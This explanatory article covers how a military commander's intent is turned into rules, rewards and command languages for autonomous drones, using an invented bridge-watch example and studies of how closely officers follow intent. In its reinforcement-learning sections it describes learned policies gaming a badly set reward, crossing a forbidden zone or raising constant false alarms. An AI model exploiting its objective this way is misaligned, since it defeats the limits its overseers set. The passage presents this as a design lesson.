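# Combining doctrine-based rules with learned optimisation in military command and control

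## What are commander's intent, doctrine and learned optimisation?

Command and control is the authority and arrangements by which a military commander directs forces towards a mission. Until recently, those arrangements linked only people. Armed forces now also give tasks to autonomous systems, such as drones that choose their own routes, so engineers have to link what the commander wants to what the machine does. They can write that link as rules, often drawn from doctrine, which is a force's published guidance on how to operate. They can also let a computer find the behaviour by trial and error in a simulation, scoring each attempt. A hybrid system uses both written rules and learned behaviour to determine what the machine does.

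### Intent, mission command and initiative

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes command as a human activity that carries personal responsibility and accountability. Control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. A staff often exercises this authority by checking that the operation is on course and correcting it if not.

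A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Armed forces define its contents slightly differently. The Australian definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) applies to military robots, includes all three parts. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines intent by purpose and end state, and lets the commander add key tasks, the few things the force as a whole must do. NATO prescribes no format but gives purpose and objectives as the usual content. These differences hardly matter to officers, but they do matter to programmers, who must supply a method if the intent doesn't include one.

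A commander's intent is deliberately short. The U.S. Army advises that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember it without the written order in front of them. Such a short statement can guide them only because they share years of training, a professional vocabulary and some idea of what their commander is like. A machine lacks that background unless an engineer supplies it.

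Intent matters most under mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. The approach goes back to Prussia, where reformers concluded after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and needed authority to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to their subordinates. The German drill regulations of 1888 codified the practice, known as *Auftragstaktik*. American officers had sometimes worked the same way. The U.S. Army reprints a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources, and promised to "leave you free to execute it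 in your own way". Sherman replied with his own plan and added that he would keep that army too busy to send troops against anyone else, which Grant's instructions to him had not spelled out.

Disciplined initiative is independent action by a subordinate within the commander's intent, and the U.S. Army makes it a duty. Subordinates follow an order until they realise that an unforeseen enemy action or a better opportunity has made it unsuitable. They then tell the commander what they propose or, if they have no time or no working radio, act and report later. When they are unsure whether to ask or to act, they should act, as long as the action is within the intent.

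A programmer could probably write down much of that procedure. Its trigger is harder to specify. Software can check whether the radio works and how many minutes remain, but noticing that a plan has stopped making sense requires some grasp of its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment, drawn from earlier work by Bunker, of which principles of mission command apply to machines. The assessment is "yes" for risk acceptance and competence, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sensible, because a simple task converts easily into instructions, whereas a broad mission carries implied tasks and dependencies that nobody wrote down.

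Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but remain accountable for what those subordinates do. This principle becomes contentious when the subordinate is a machine.

### Four drones and a bridge

In an invented example, a battalion commander holds a bridge and wants 30 minutes' warning of any enemy approach, because a reserve company needs about that long to move up and defend it. Four unarmed camera drones watch two areas, sector A and sector B, with two drones starting over each. The drones may not enter zone Red, a strip along an international border where a flight could look like a provocation.

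The commander can say what they want in one sentence, and a human scout platoon could start work on it at once. The platoon leader would ask a question or two, look at the map, and fill in the rest from experience.

### Doctrine, rules of engagement and orders

Three kinds of written direction apply to the drones, and some are more binding than others. Doctrine is authoritative, but officers apply it with judgement. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) calls the alliance's planning policy "prescriptive" and its doctrine "descriptive", meant to provide standard terms and processes. Programming a doctrinal principle as an unbreakable rule therefore changes its meaning, but treating it as a mere suggestion discards what the force has learned.

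Doctrine also changes, and it has been changing fast lately. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*, Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, says that most of the past year's effort went into fielding drones and learning to use them, and that it becomes clearer what to put in doctrine as units gain expertise. The Army updated its main operations manual in March 2025. According to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. Army updates doctrine across force to integrate drone lessons*, the update introduced an imperative to make contact with the enemy using sensors and unmanned systems, which is roughly what the battalion commander at the bridge is doing. Software built on last year's doctrine can therefore become outdated even if it still works as designed.

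Rules of engagement, which NATO describes as "guidance and directives", set out when, where and how military units may use force. NATO extends them to conduct that others might see as provocative, which is why zone Red falls under them. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, authorises the rules. A commander at any level may request a change, with reasons, through the chain of command, but the council decides. Two complications matter for software: the rules do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves, and each nation may add its own restrictions, so drones from two countries on the same task could carry different limits.

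An order assigns tasks for one operation. U.S. Army orders have five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Under mission command, the order emphasizes results, and each task to a subordinate unit states who, what, when, where and why, with the most weight on why. Who, when and where are fairly easy to store in a database. "What" is harder to store, and "why", which is the part a subordinate needs when things go wrong, has no obvious field.

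| | Who can change it | At the bridge | Natural form in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The force's doctrine writers; users may depart from it with judgement | Find the enemy with sensors before soldiers meet him | A default, with stated conditions for setting it aside |
| Rules of engagement | A political authority, on request | No flight into zone Red | A check on every action, which neither the operator nor the training process can alter |
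| Order | The commander who issued it | Watch A and B; give 30 minutes' warning | Goals and settings that apply to one mission and then expire |

### Scripted agents and learned policies

An agent is a program that uses information about its surroundings to choose actions. A scripted agent follows rules that people wrote in advance and does not learn. A script for one drone might read: if the battery is below 20 per cent, fly home; otherwise, if a vehicle is moving towards the bridge, report it and follow; otherwise, fly the next leg of the search pattern. Because the battery rule comes first, a drone with a low battery will abandon a vehicle it is following. Programmers often arrange these rules as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that the agent checks in a fixed order.

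An officer can read this script before the mission, object to it, and know what the drone will do in each case it covers. The script fails in cases it leaves out. If the enemy comes down the river in boats, for example, no condition matches and the drone carries on with its search pattern.

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a scoring rule, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the drones, the enemy and civilian traffic, the charge in each battery, and the wind. A drone's sensors detect only part of the state, called the drone's *observation*. An *action* is something the drone can choose to do, such as turn left, climb or send a report. The *policy* determines how the drone acts on what it observes. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable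 numbers, which outputs a probability for each possible action. After every action the state changes and the drone receives a *reward*, a single number.

Suppose that the designer of the bridge watch chooses these rewards: +10 for an enemy approach reported at least 30 minutes ahead, −10 for one reported late or missed, −1 for a false alarm, and −5 for each minute in zone Red. Training does not maximise the next reward alone, because a good turn now may pay off much later. It maximises the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards,

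G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ once more. The discount keeps the sum finite over an endless task: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100. The sum is an expected value, an average over many possible runs, because the enemy's route, the weather and the policy's own choices all vary.

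The discount factor, γ, affects how far ahead the drones plan. Suppose each step is one minute. With γ = 0.99, a reward 30 minutes away counts for about 74 per cent of its full value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 4 per cent, so the drones gain almost no reward for taking up a position now that will matter in half an hour. Whoever picks γ is therefore making a military decision about how the bridge is watched, probably without consulting the battalion commander.

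Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The computer runs the task many times, adds up the discounted rewards, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher totals than expected become more likely and the others less likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted network. If search patterns lead to higher rewards, the policy learns to fly the drone in them without anyone telling it to. It may also learn behaviour, good or bad, that no officer would have thought of.

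The example's penalty for entering zone Red is badly chosen. Suppose a drone could catch an approaching column in time only by cutting across the zone for one minute. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut incurs a penalty of 5 but turns a −10 into a +10, so the highest-scoring policy takes it, even though the designer meant to forbid entry. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would stop the shortcut, but a gust of wind can push a drone over a line, and a policy trained under that penalty may keep so far from the border that it leaves the edge of a sector unwatched. These problems are a reason to check every action separately when a limit is absolute.

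### Why training takes place in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts. Learning to fly a two-hour watch might plausibly need a million practice runs, which would take about 228 years if flown for real one after another. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time cuts this to 2,000 hours, and a hundred copies running in parallel finish in less than a day.

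The policy also performs badly early in training. Its drones fly into hillsides, run out of battery and stray across borders, and it improves only because those runs receive low scores. In a simulator, a crash destroys no real drone and the next run starts immediately. There is also no real enemy to practise against in peacetime, while a simulated one can attack by a different route each time.

A less obvious reason is that the training program needs a record of what actually happened to compute a reward. A simulator holds the position of every enemy vehicle, so the program can detect that a column passed through sector B unseen and subtract 10 from the reward. In the field, people can't score the miss until the column turns up at the bridge, and they may never be able to if it turns back on the way.

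### Two gaps

Between the commander's sentence and a drone's turn to the left there are two places where meaning can leak away.

One gap lies between the commander's words and a formal objective, meaning the reward, goal or rule that the machine works with. "Thirty minutes' warning of any enemy approach" requires different search areas for different enemies, because vehicles at 30 kilometres an hour cover 15 kilometres in that time and soldiers on foot at 5 kilometres an hour cover 2.5. The order also leaves open whether the clock starts when a camera picks up the column or when the report reaches the commander, and whether two men with a rifle count as an approach. Knowing the order's purpose resolves some of this ambiguity. Because the warning exists to get a reserve company to the bridge, 25 minutes is still valuable, and a false alarm only disturbs the company's sleep. If the commander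 instead meant to blow up the bridge on receiving the warning, a false alarm would be a disaster. The penalty for a false alarm should be very different in the two cases, even though the order is worded identically. If the designer forgets to include a penalty, the best policy is to report an enemy approach every minute of the day.

The other gap is between the formal objective and the policy's behaviour in the field. Training may settle on a policy that scores well but not as well as it could. The more common worry is that the simulator differs from the world. For example, the simulated enemy may always have kept to roads, or the simulated cameras may have worked in fog. Catching 95 per cent of approaches in simulation is evidence only of how a policy performs against that enemy and in that weather. The problem is worse in war than for, say, a warehouse robot. Hepworth and colleagues name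 a thinking adversary as one of the things that set military robotics apart, since the opponent is actively trying to disrupt the system and will look for whatever its designers left out.

Distinguishing the two gaps matters because fixing one does not fix the other. Even in a perfect simulator, drones will learn to raise constant false alarms if that earns the most reward. As a rough test, the objective is wrong if the drones misbehave in the simulator while scoring highly. If they behave well in the simulator but badly over the real sectors, they have encountered something the simulator lacked.

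Scripted agents have the same two gaps. Someone had to decide that "enemy approach" means "vehicle moving towards the bridge", which translates the commander's words imperfectly, as the boats show. A condition such as "vehicle moving" also depends on a camera that may fail in rain. With a script, however, a person can find the faulty line and read it. Human subordinates also misread intent, more often than one might expect, so it is fairer to compare a machine with them than with a perfectly obedient subordinate.

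### Vertical and lateral consistency

Consistency under command means that subordinates' actions agree with the commander's intent (vertical consistency) and with one another (lateral consistency). A group can have either without the other. If all four drones keep perfect spacing and share everything they see while following a supply truck away from the bridge, they have lateral consistency but not vertical consistency, because the commander gets no warning.

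Now suppose that a column appears in sector A. Each of the two drones over sector B calculates that another camera on the column would confirm the sighting sooner, based on the assumption that the other drone will stay behind. Either drone could leave alone and serve the intent, but both leave, so no drone remains over sector B.

Doctrine for human forces already deals with both the vertical and the lateral side. Vertically, the U.S. Army requires every commander's intent to fit within the intents of the next two levels up. Laterally, NATO requires coordination whenever two or more units operate in the same space, and describes a trade-off between two ways of achieving it. Units can agree in advance on what each will do, which addresses the risks but takes a lot of staff work and rehearsal. Or they can adjust to one another as events unfold, which is faster and leaves more room for mission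 command, but a unit acting on its own without the full picture may fire on friendly troops.

The U.S. Army asks subordinates who are considering a departure from the plan to judge whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. A drone over sector B could judge the first from its own camera and a good enough statement of the mission, but to judge the second it has to know or guess what the other three drones are about to do.

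## How closely do human subordinates follow a commander's intent?

Mission command relies on subordinates to work out what their commander would want once the plan has failed. Few researchers have measured how well they do it. In the most detailed experiment, U.S. Army officers did what their commander wanted in a third to a half of cases, depending on how strictly one counts.

### Thirty-two decisions

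*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an experiment with four active-duty battalions (two armour, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry). Four company commanders from each battalion took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought they were practising orders, and only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that the experiment was about intent.

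An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's aim. In the other, the company had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The plan covered neither case, but the investigator judged that the intent statement contained enough to decide what to do in both. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders read the reports and reasoned aloud on video, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his intent.

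Sixteen officers each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53 per cent). After reviewing the recordings, the researchers discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had correctly stayed where he was, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the company and battalion commanders had chosen substantially different actions, but the battalion commander accepted the response because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 of the 32 responses, or 34 per cent.

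There is good reason to discount the coincidences, since an officer who is right because he misread a report will probably be wrong next time. Discounting the other three cases is harder to justify, because mission command asks subordinates to act within the intent, and there may be several ways to do that. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, makes this objection in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). He says the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with the action they had predicted, instead of asking whether it served their purpose. Restoring the three cases gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 responses that the commanders rejected may also have been within the intent, in which case even 53 per cent is too low.

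The sample is also small. If the 32 responses were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 20 to 52 per cent for the strict count and 36 to 69 per cent for the commanders' own count. The real uncertainty is larger because the responses are not independent, since each officer answered twice and each battalion had one order and one judge. One battalion commander who wrote a muddled intent or marked harshly would affect a quarter of the data.

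### Where the company commanders went wrong

The officers who matched their commander's intent started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures in the battalion order, and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The officers who failed to match the intent generally did not refer to the intent statement.

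They made other mistakes too. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the whole battalion's purpose. A few would not act until they had more information. One ordered his company to a new position without enough time to get there, so the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. Sometimes the two levels of command disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant. If one officer takes "delay" to mean holding a line until a certain hour and another thinks it means giving ground slowly, they can do opposite things in response to the same order.

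Only some of these are failures to understand intent. Agreeing on definitions would fix the problem with "delay", but it wouldn't help an officer who misjudges how long a company takes to move. The 34 per cent therefore reflects the whole process, from the writing of the order to the subordinate's tactical skill. A machine would probably fail at different points in that process. Software can easily calculate travel times, but a scripted agent is built to keep following a procedure even after the procedure has stopped making sense.

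The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had worked for them longer did no better at following their intent. With only 16 officers, though, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

People outside the army make similar mistakes. Shattuck and Woods cite earlier research on nuclear power plants, where some operators kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed, while others departed from it without knowing enough to reach the goal. They also cite a field study of technicians using an expert system, a program that gives advice from written rules, in which correct solutions departed from the prescribed path in 78 per cent of cases.

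### What commanders write, and what they leave out

The people who write the intent are partly to blame. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 intent statements and found they ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. The longest would fill about a page, though the U.S. Army recommends a brief paragraph.

Intent statements are often long because they specify too much of the method. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center, who took pride in his intent statements, wrote one that told an infantry unit which hill to secure and told a second unit to pin the enemy's advance guard and destroy it with an enveloping attack. Under its wording, a subordinate who could not do one of those things would have failed to achieve the intent. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked what his mission really was. The brigade commander pointed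 to one task and said that unless the battalion got it right, another task force would not be able to get through. That answer was arguably the better intent statement because it explained the purpose of the battalion's task.

Shattuck and Woods describe the difference as one between paths and states. A path is a list of steps, with prepared alternatives for obstacles the planners foresaw. If an obstacle appears that nobody foresaw, the subordinate has no guidance from the path. A state is a situation to bring about, and the subordinate is free to look for another route to it. For the drones at the bridge, "fly these six legs over sector B" is a path and "the reserve company gets 30 minutes' warning" is a state.

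Giving subordinates little more than an end state can also cause problems, as it did for Israel in the Sinai campaign of 1956. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, said that he could point out the Suez Canal on a map to a unit commander, name the line of advance, and tell him to be there in 48 hours and not to signal for more men, arms or vehicles. After giving such orders, he had little means of influencing the battle. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later admitted that with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, the army's capacity for misadventure was limitless. According to TIME's review of his account, Israeli gunners also knocked out eight of their own army's tanks in five minutes, but the tanks carried no markings, so loose command was not the only cause.

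Israel still won on the ground. The brigades knew where they were supposed to go, so they had a good deal of vertical consistency, but they had very little lateral consistency, which a tougher enemy might have exploited.

### Measuring agreement by ranking

Shattuck's method scores each response as a match or a mismatch, which discards a lot of information. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested a finer measure in a simulated law enforcement task. The leader and the subordinate each rank the same list of possible actions, and the score is the correlation between the two rankings. A common formula for this is Spearman's,

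ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks given to an option. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones score −1.

Suppose a lieutenant controls the four drones at the bridge, and fog settles over sector B. The battalion commander and three lieutenants separately rank five responses, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Response to the fog | Commander | Lt Adams | Lt Brown | Lt Clark |
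|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the reserve company to get ready | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Move one drone from sector A to the edge of the fog | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fly sector B's drones lower | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep to the planned search pattern | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Land sector B's drones until the fog lifts | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Σd² | | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| ρ | | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Clark, who would carry on as planned, scores 0. Adams and Brown both score 0.9, but only Brown would do what the commander wants most, so Shattuck's method would have counted Brown as a match and Adams as a mismatch. Adams is within the intent if the commander would have been content with their second choice, which the correlation does not measure. A simple remedy is to have the commander also mark which options are unacceptable. A short list also makes high scores by chance more likely, and someone ranking these five options at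 random would score 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries.

Winner and colleagues used the measure to compare intents that stated the commander's preference for particular actions with intents that stated the values by which to choose between actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, stating values produced closer agreement. In fog at the bridge, a subordinate could still use "an early, doubtful warning is better than a late, certain one", but not "cover any gap with a drone from sector A" if the drones over sector A were also blind. This is encouraging for engineers, because they can put a trade-off between early and certain warnings into a reward.

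In an army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy asked Australian brigade commanders and their subordinates to rank four possible reactions to situations described in one sentence each, as Stouffer and Farley's volume recounts. His sample was too small for formal analysis, but in one situation three subordinates largely agreed with one another and not with their superior. Comparing only the subordinates' answers would not have revealed this disagreement.

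In both experiments, subordinates were given the options and did not have to think of their own. In *The shared priorities measure as a way of assessing team strategic awareness* (Berggren, Johansson and colleagues, 2014), teams generated the items themselves before ranking them, which is closer to what an officer has to do when the plan fails.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated Shattuck's experiment with new battalions. Later researchers changed the method, so their figures can't simply be set beside his.

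One such study took place during a multinational planning exercise. More than 100 staff members judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. The commander, a U.S. Marine Corps major-general, helped to word the statements. The staff were right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so their score is what someone would get by knowing 40 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest. According to the review in Stouffer and Farley, staff in non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident, while the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. A plausible reason is that orders concentrate on what a commander wants, so people have to learn what he doesn't want in other ways.

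Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, also had staff in the exercise rate how consistent other teams' actions were with their own and with the commander's intent. He judged common intent to be between medium and low. Procedures also changed partway through the exercise, and the staff were unable to produce the order that the planning was for. Poor agreement may have contributed to these problems, but they could equally have caused the poor agreement.

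Practice may help subordinates follow a commander's intent. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a training method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. A leader describes a situation, asks "what if" questions, and discusses the subordinates' answers and reasoning. After 45 to 75 minutes, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire with five-point scales matched their leader's more closely, and 70 per cent of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. There was no control group, so the gain could have come from an hour's conversation about anything, or from answering similar questions twice. The soldiers never had to act on what they had learned, and some of the teams had only just met, with a randomly chosen leader.

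### Giving a machine the same test

These studies discredit the idea that trained officers reliably do what their commander wants when surprised, but they are too weak to set a pass mark for machines. If a machine matched its commander in 60 per cent of new situations, that would not show it had beaten human officers, because the situations might be easier or the judge more generous.

A fair comparison would give officers and machines the same test. A commander would write an order and, before seeing any answers, record the preferred response to each unexpected event and any other acceptable responses. Both groups would then respond to the same reports, and the commander would judge the answers without knowing which came from whom. Some software can take a written intent directly, but in other cases engineers have to translate it first, so the score depends on their translation as well as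 on the machine.

Shattuck identified coincidental matches by listening to officers think aloud. Testers would need a different check for machines, because a drone's learned policy produces no such commentary and a language model's written explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer. They can instead keep the situation the same and change the intent. Suppose a drone at the bridge gets a blurred image that might show an enemy column. It should report at once if the commander will use the warning to bring up the reserve company, but confirm the sighting first if the commander will respond by blowing up the bridge. If the drone reports at once in both cases, it is right in the first only by luck.

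## How can a written intent be put into a form a machine can use?

A drone can respond to its commander's intent only if that intent affects something in its software. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much commanders have to adapt the way they express their intent. Some require an artificial language with fixed words and grammar. Others accept ordinary writing or speech and use software to turn it into something a machine can execute, though the software then has to infer more of the meaning.

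### The bridge order as goal, constraints and priorities

Most of these methods aim to turn a written intent into goals, constraints and priorities. A goal is a state to bring about, a constraint is a condition that no action may break, and priorities determine which goals to give up when the drones can't achieve them all.

| | The order for the four drones |
|---|---|
| Goal | The battalion hears of any enemy approach at least 30 minutes before the enemy can reach the bridge |
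| Constraint | No drone enters zone Red |
| Priorities | Warn early even if the sighting is doubtful; keep some watch on both sectors before getting a better view of one |
| Purpose | The reserve company needs about 30 minutes to move up and defend the bridge |

The commander never stated the priorities. Whoever translates the order has to infer them from the purpose, and for a machine they eventually have to become numbers. Suppose a camera shows a blurred shape that is an enemy column with probability p, and waiting for a clearer picture would make a true warning late. With the rewards used earlier (+10 for a timely report, −10 for a late one, −1 for a false alarm), reporting at once earns 10p − (1 − p) on average, and waiting earns −10p. Reporting is better when

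10p − (1 − p) > −10p, which means p > 1/21.

The drone should therefore report anything with at least about a 5 per cent chance of being the enemy. If the commander means to blow up the bridge when warned, the designer might set the penalty for a false alarm at 100, which raises the threshold to 83 per cent. The designer can't choose between 1 and 100 without knowing the commander's purpose.

If the translation omits the purpose, the drones also can't adjust when circumstances change. Suppose shelling blocks the reserve company's road and the journey now takes 45 minutes. The drones should start looking for vehicles 22.5 kilometres out instead of 15. Software could make that change itself if the translation linked the warning time to the company's travel time. If the translation contains only "30 minutes", the drones will keep sending warnings too late to help.

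Even an intent that states its purpose omits information a machine needs. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, concluded that an intent statement alone will not be enough for robots to complete most tasks. A robot that detects objects must know which ones matter to the mission, and one that works alongside soldiers must know the timing of events and how to recognise the start of a new phase. Much of this information is elsewhere in the order, so a translator that processes only the intent paragraph will miss it.

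### Formal command languages

A Battle Management Language is an artificial language for military orders, requests and reports, designed so that each sentence has only one meaning. In the 2000s Schade and Hieb developed a grammar for one, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. It takes its vocabulary from a NATO data model, which defines standard terms for units, tasks, places and times. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that data model entries alone cannot adequately express a commander's goals and concept of operations, and that a tasking language also needs a grammar.

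Borgers, Spaans and colleagues, in *Using a Command and Control Language to Simulate Operations*, set out its main rules. The execution paragraph of an order has the form

`S → CI OB* C_Sp* C_T*`

where CI is the command intent, OB a basic order giving a task to a unit, C_Sp coordination in space and C_T coordination in time. An asterisk means that there can be any number of that item. Each basic order has the form

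`OB → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected|Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. The verb determines which other parts the sentence needs. "Defend" requires an opponent and a place, for example, while "advance" requires a route and no opponent. The label is a unique name by which other sentences can refer to the task, and a modifier can add that the unit should hurry or should take no risks. An order to two of the drones might look roughly like this:

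`observe | battalion | drones 1 and 2 | sector A | from 0600 | until 0800 | to warn the reserve company | task-1`

Reports have a similar structure and include a certainty, so a drone could send its blurred image as a doubtful sighting.

The grammar ensures that an order is well formed, but it does not determine what a drone does when told to "observe". Borgers and colleagues faced this problem when they connected the language to a Dutch army training simulator. They built a software agent to command each of eight units, and a ninth to pass simple orders to the simulator. A reconnaissance section searched for enemy vehicles, its company commander decided whether to call for fire or send the section another way, and a fire support team chose between mortars and howitzers. The agents exchanged all their orders and reports in the language and could complete the scenario without a human operator.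 In some runs the enemy reacted too quickly and the reconnaissance section had to fight, which usually ended badly.

The NATO data model defines "reconnaissance" in English and by reference to doctrine, neither of which the agents could use. It also does not specify how to carry one out. The programmers therefore had to express the meaning themselves as rules for the agents: 14 shared by all agents, another 9 for the reconnaissance section, and at least 11 for the company commander. A different team could write different rules, and the same valid order would then produce a different reconnaissance.

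The "Why" part of an order has a similar weakness. The grammar includes a place for the purpose, but the purpose has no effect unless a rule uses it. When the simulator received an order to move, it sent the unit to its destination regardless of the purpose.

The experiment is evidence that the approach can work, but it doesn't show that the language covers what a battalion needs. The scenario was simple, the team had to extend the language to run it, and Hieb was one of the experimenters. A standards body for military simulation published a version of the language in 2014 and later began work on a successor.

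Formal languages are precise because the commander's staff translate the intent into them. If the vocabulary has no verb for what the commander wants, the staff have to pick the nearest one, and the software will have no record that the verb is an approximation.

### Free text and the back brief

In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) let the commander write the intent in ordinary language. Planning software can run many courses of action through a simulated battle, but it needs criteria for a good result, and those depend on the intent. At present somebody has to program the intent by hand, which takes time that a staff may not have.

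Their tool analyses the commander's words and grammar to find the relevant information. It then displays this information as a *back brief*, the military term for a subordinate explaining an order back to the commander who gave it. Finally, it produces a measure of effectiveness, which a computer can calculate for each course of action.

For the bridge, a simple measure would be the share of simulated approaches that the battalion hears about at least 30 minutes ahead. A plan that gave 29 minutes' warning every time would score zero, though it would be almost as useful as one that gave 30. A better measure would give partial credit for shorter warnings, perhaps falling to zero at 10 minutes. The commander didn't specify how fast the credit should fall, so the tool or its designer has to set the rate.

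Schadd and colleagues proposed a quantitative metric for how well a tool understands an intent, which in principle lets engineers compare tools on the same texts. They also tested the results with platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by the level of understanding and liked the feedback. The test was qualitative and gives no error rate, and the officers may have been surprised because they expected little of a computer. Their approval of the feedback is more informative, because it suggests that commanders would be willing to check a machine's interpretation.

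### Language models with a closed list of outputs

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, can handle wording that its designers never foresaw, but it can also produce instructions that no drone can carry out. Several teams therefore let people speak or write freely but restrict what the model can pass on to the machine.

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, allow 13 commands, including survey, suspend, abort and land. They call these "intents", though the word here means a type of instruction and not a commander's purpose. Speech recognition software transcribes what the operator says, and a small language model fills in four fields:

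c = (i, t, p, k)

where i is the command, t the drone or team it addresses, p any details such as a location, and k the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. If k is high, the system acts. If k is middling, it asks for confirmation, and if k is low, it asks the operator to repeat the command. Critical commands such as abort always need confirmation.

The researchers generated synthetic speech in 11 accents and ran 10,000 trials. They compared the basic model with one that also had rules for correcting misheard words, such as "drone too" for "drone two".

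| | Noisy, basic | Noisy, corrected | Clean, basic | Clean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right command | 76% | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Right drone or team | 51% | 70% | 57% | 75% |
| Both right | 42% | 63% | 51% | 70% |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 41% | 15% | 32% | 7% |

A catastrophic failure occurs when the system wrongly executes a critical command, such as an unintended landing. The corrections helped a lot, but even with clean audio the system got the command or its target wrong 30 per cent of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by leaving the target out of 15 per cent of commands, to imitate an overloaded operator. The test also didn't include real operators, who might have stopped some of the catastrophic failures when the system asked for confirmation.

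Some errors came from the choice of words. The system often misheard "zoom", which sounds like "soon" and "zone", but recognised "altitude" almost perfectly, so designers could reduce errors by picking more distinctive words. The model also confused "abort" with "suspend". This is harder to fix, and a better microphone would not help, because "stop what you are doing" could mean either. A drone told to abort returns or lands, while one told to suspend hovers in place, so at the bridge the wrong choice could leave a sector unwatched.

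*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) accepts more complicated instructions. Its language model turns a command into a behaviour tree for a swarm of robots, using only a fixed list of actions and conditions. A typical command tells the robots to wander until they detect a target, then approach it and turn red. The model cannot execute the tree itself. An ordinary program called a parser first checks the tree and rejects it if the format is wrong or if any action is not on the list.

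Majeed and Majid compared 11 small models, chose one with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it further on 2,063 synthetic commands paired with trees. They tested it on 50 new commands, with up to two worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples | Trees accepted before training | Trees accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

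With two examples, the parser accepted 49 of the 50 trees, but this means only that those trees can run. If the commander asks for a search of sector A and the model writes a valid search of sector B, the parser will accept it. The study also measured how closely the text of each tree resembled a reference tree. However, a tree built differently may do the same job, and one that differs by a single letter may send the drones to the wrong sector. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that neither measure captures meaning, and leave running the trees and scoring the results to future work.

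### Extracting constraints from a strategy

A commander's intent usually covers a whole plan. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) used the board game Risk to test whether software can interpret intent closer to that scope. Players placed 14 troops on a map after two opponents had placed theirs. The players also described their strategy in their own words, gave each of six goals a score, and listed up to eight constraints.

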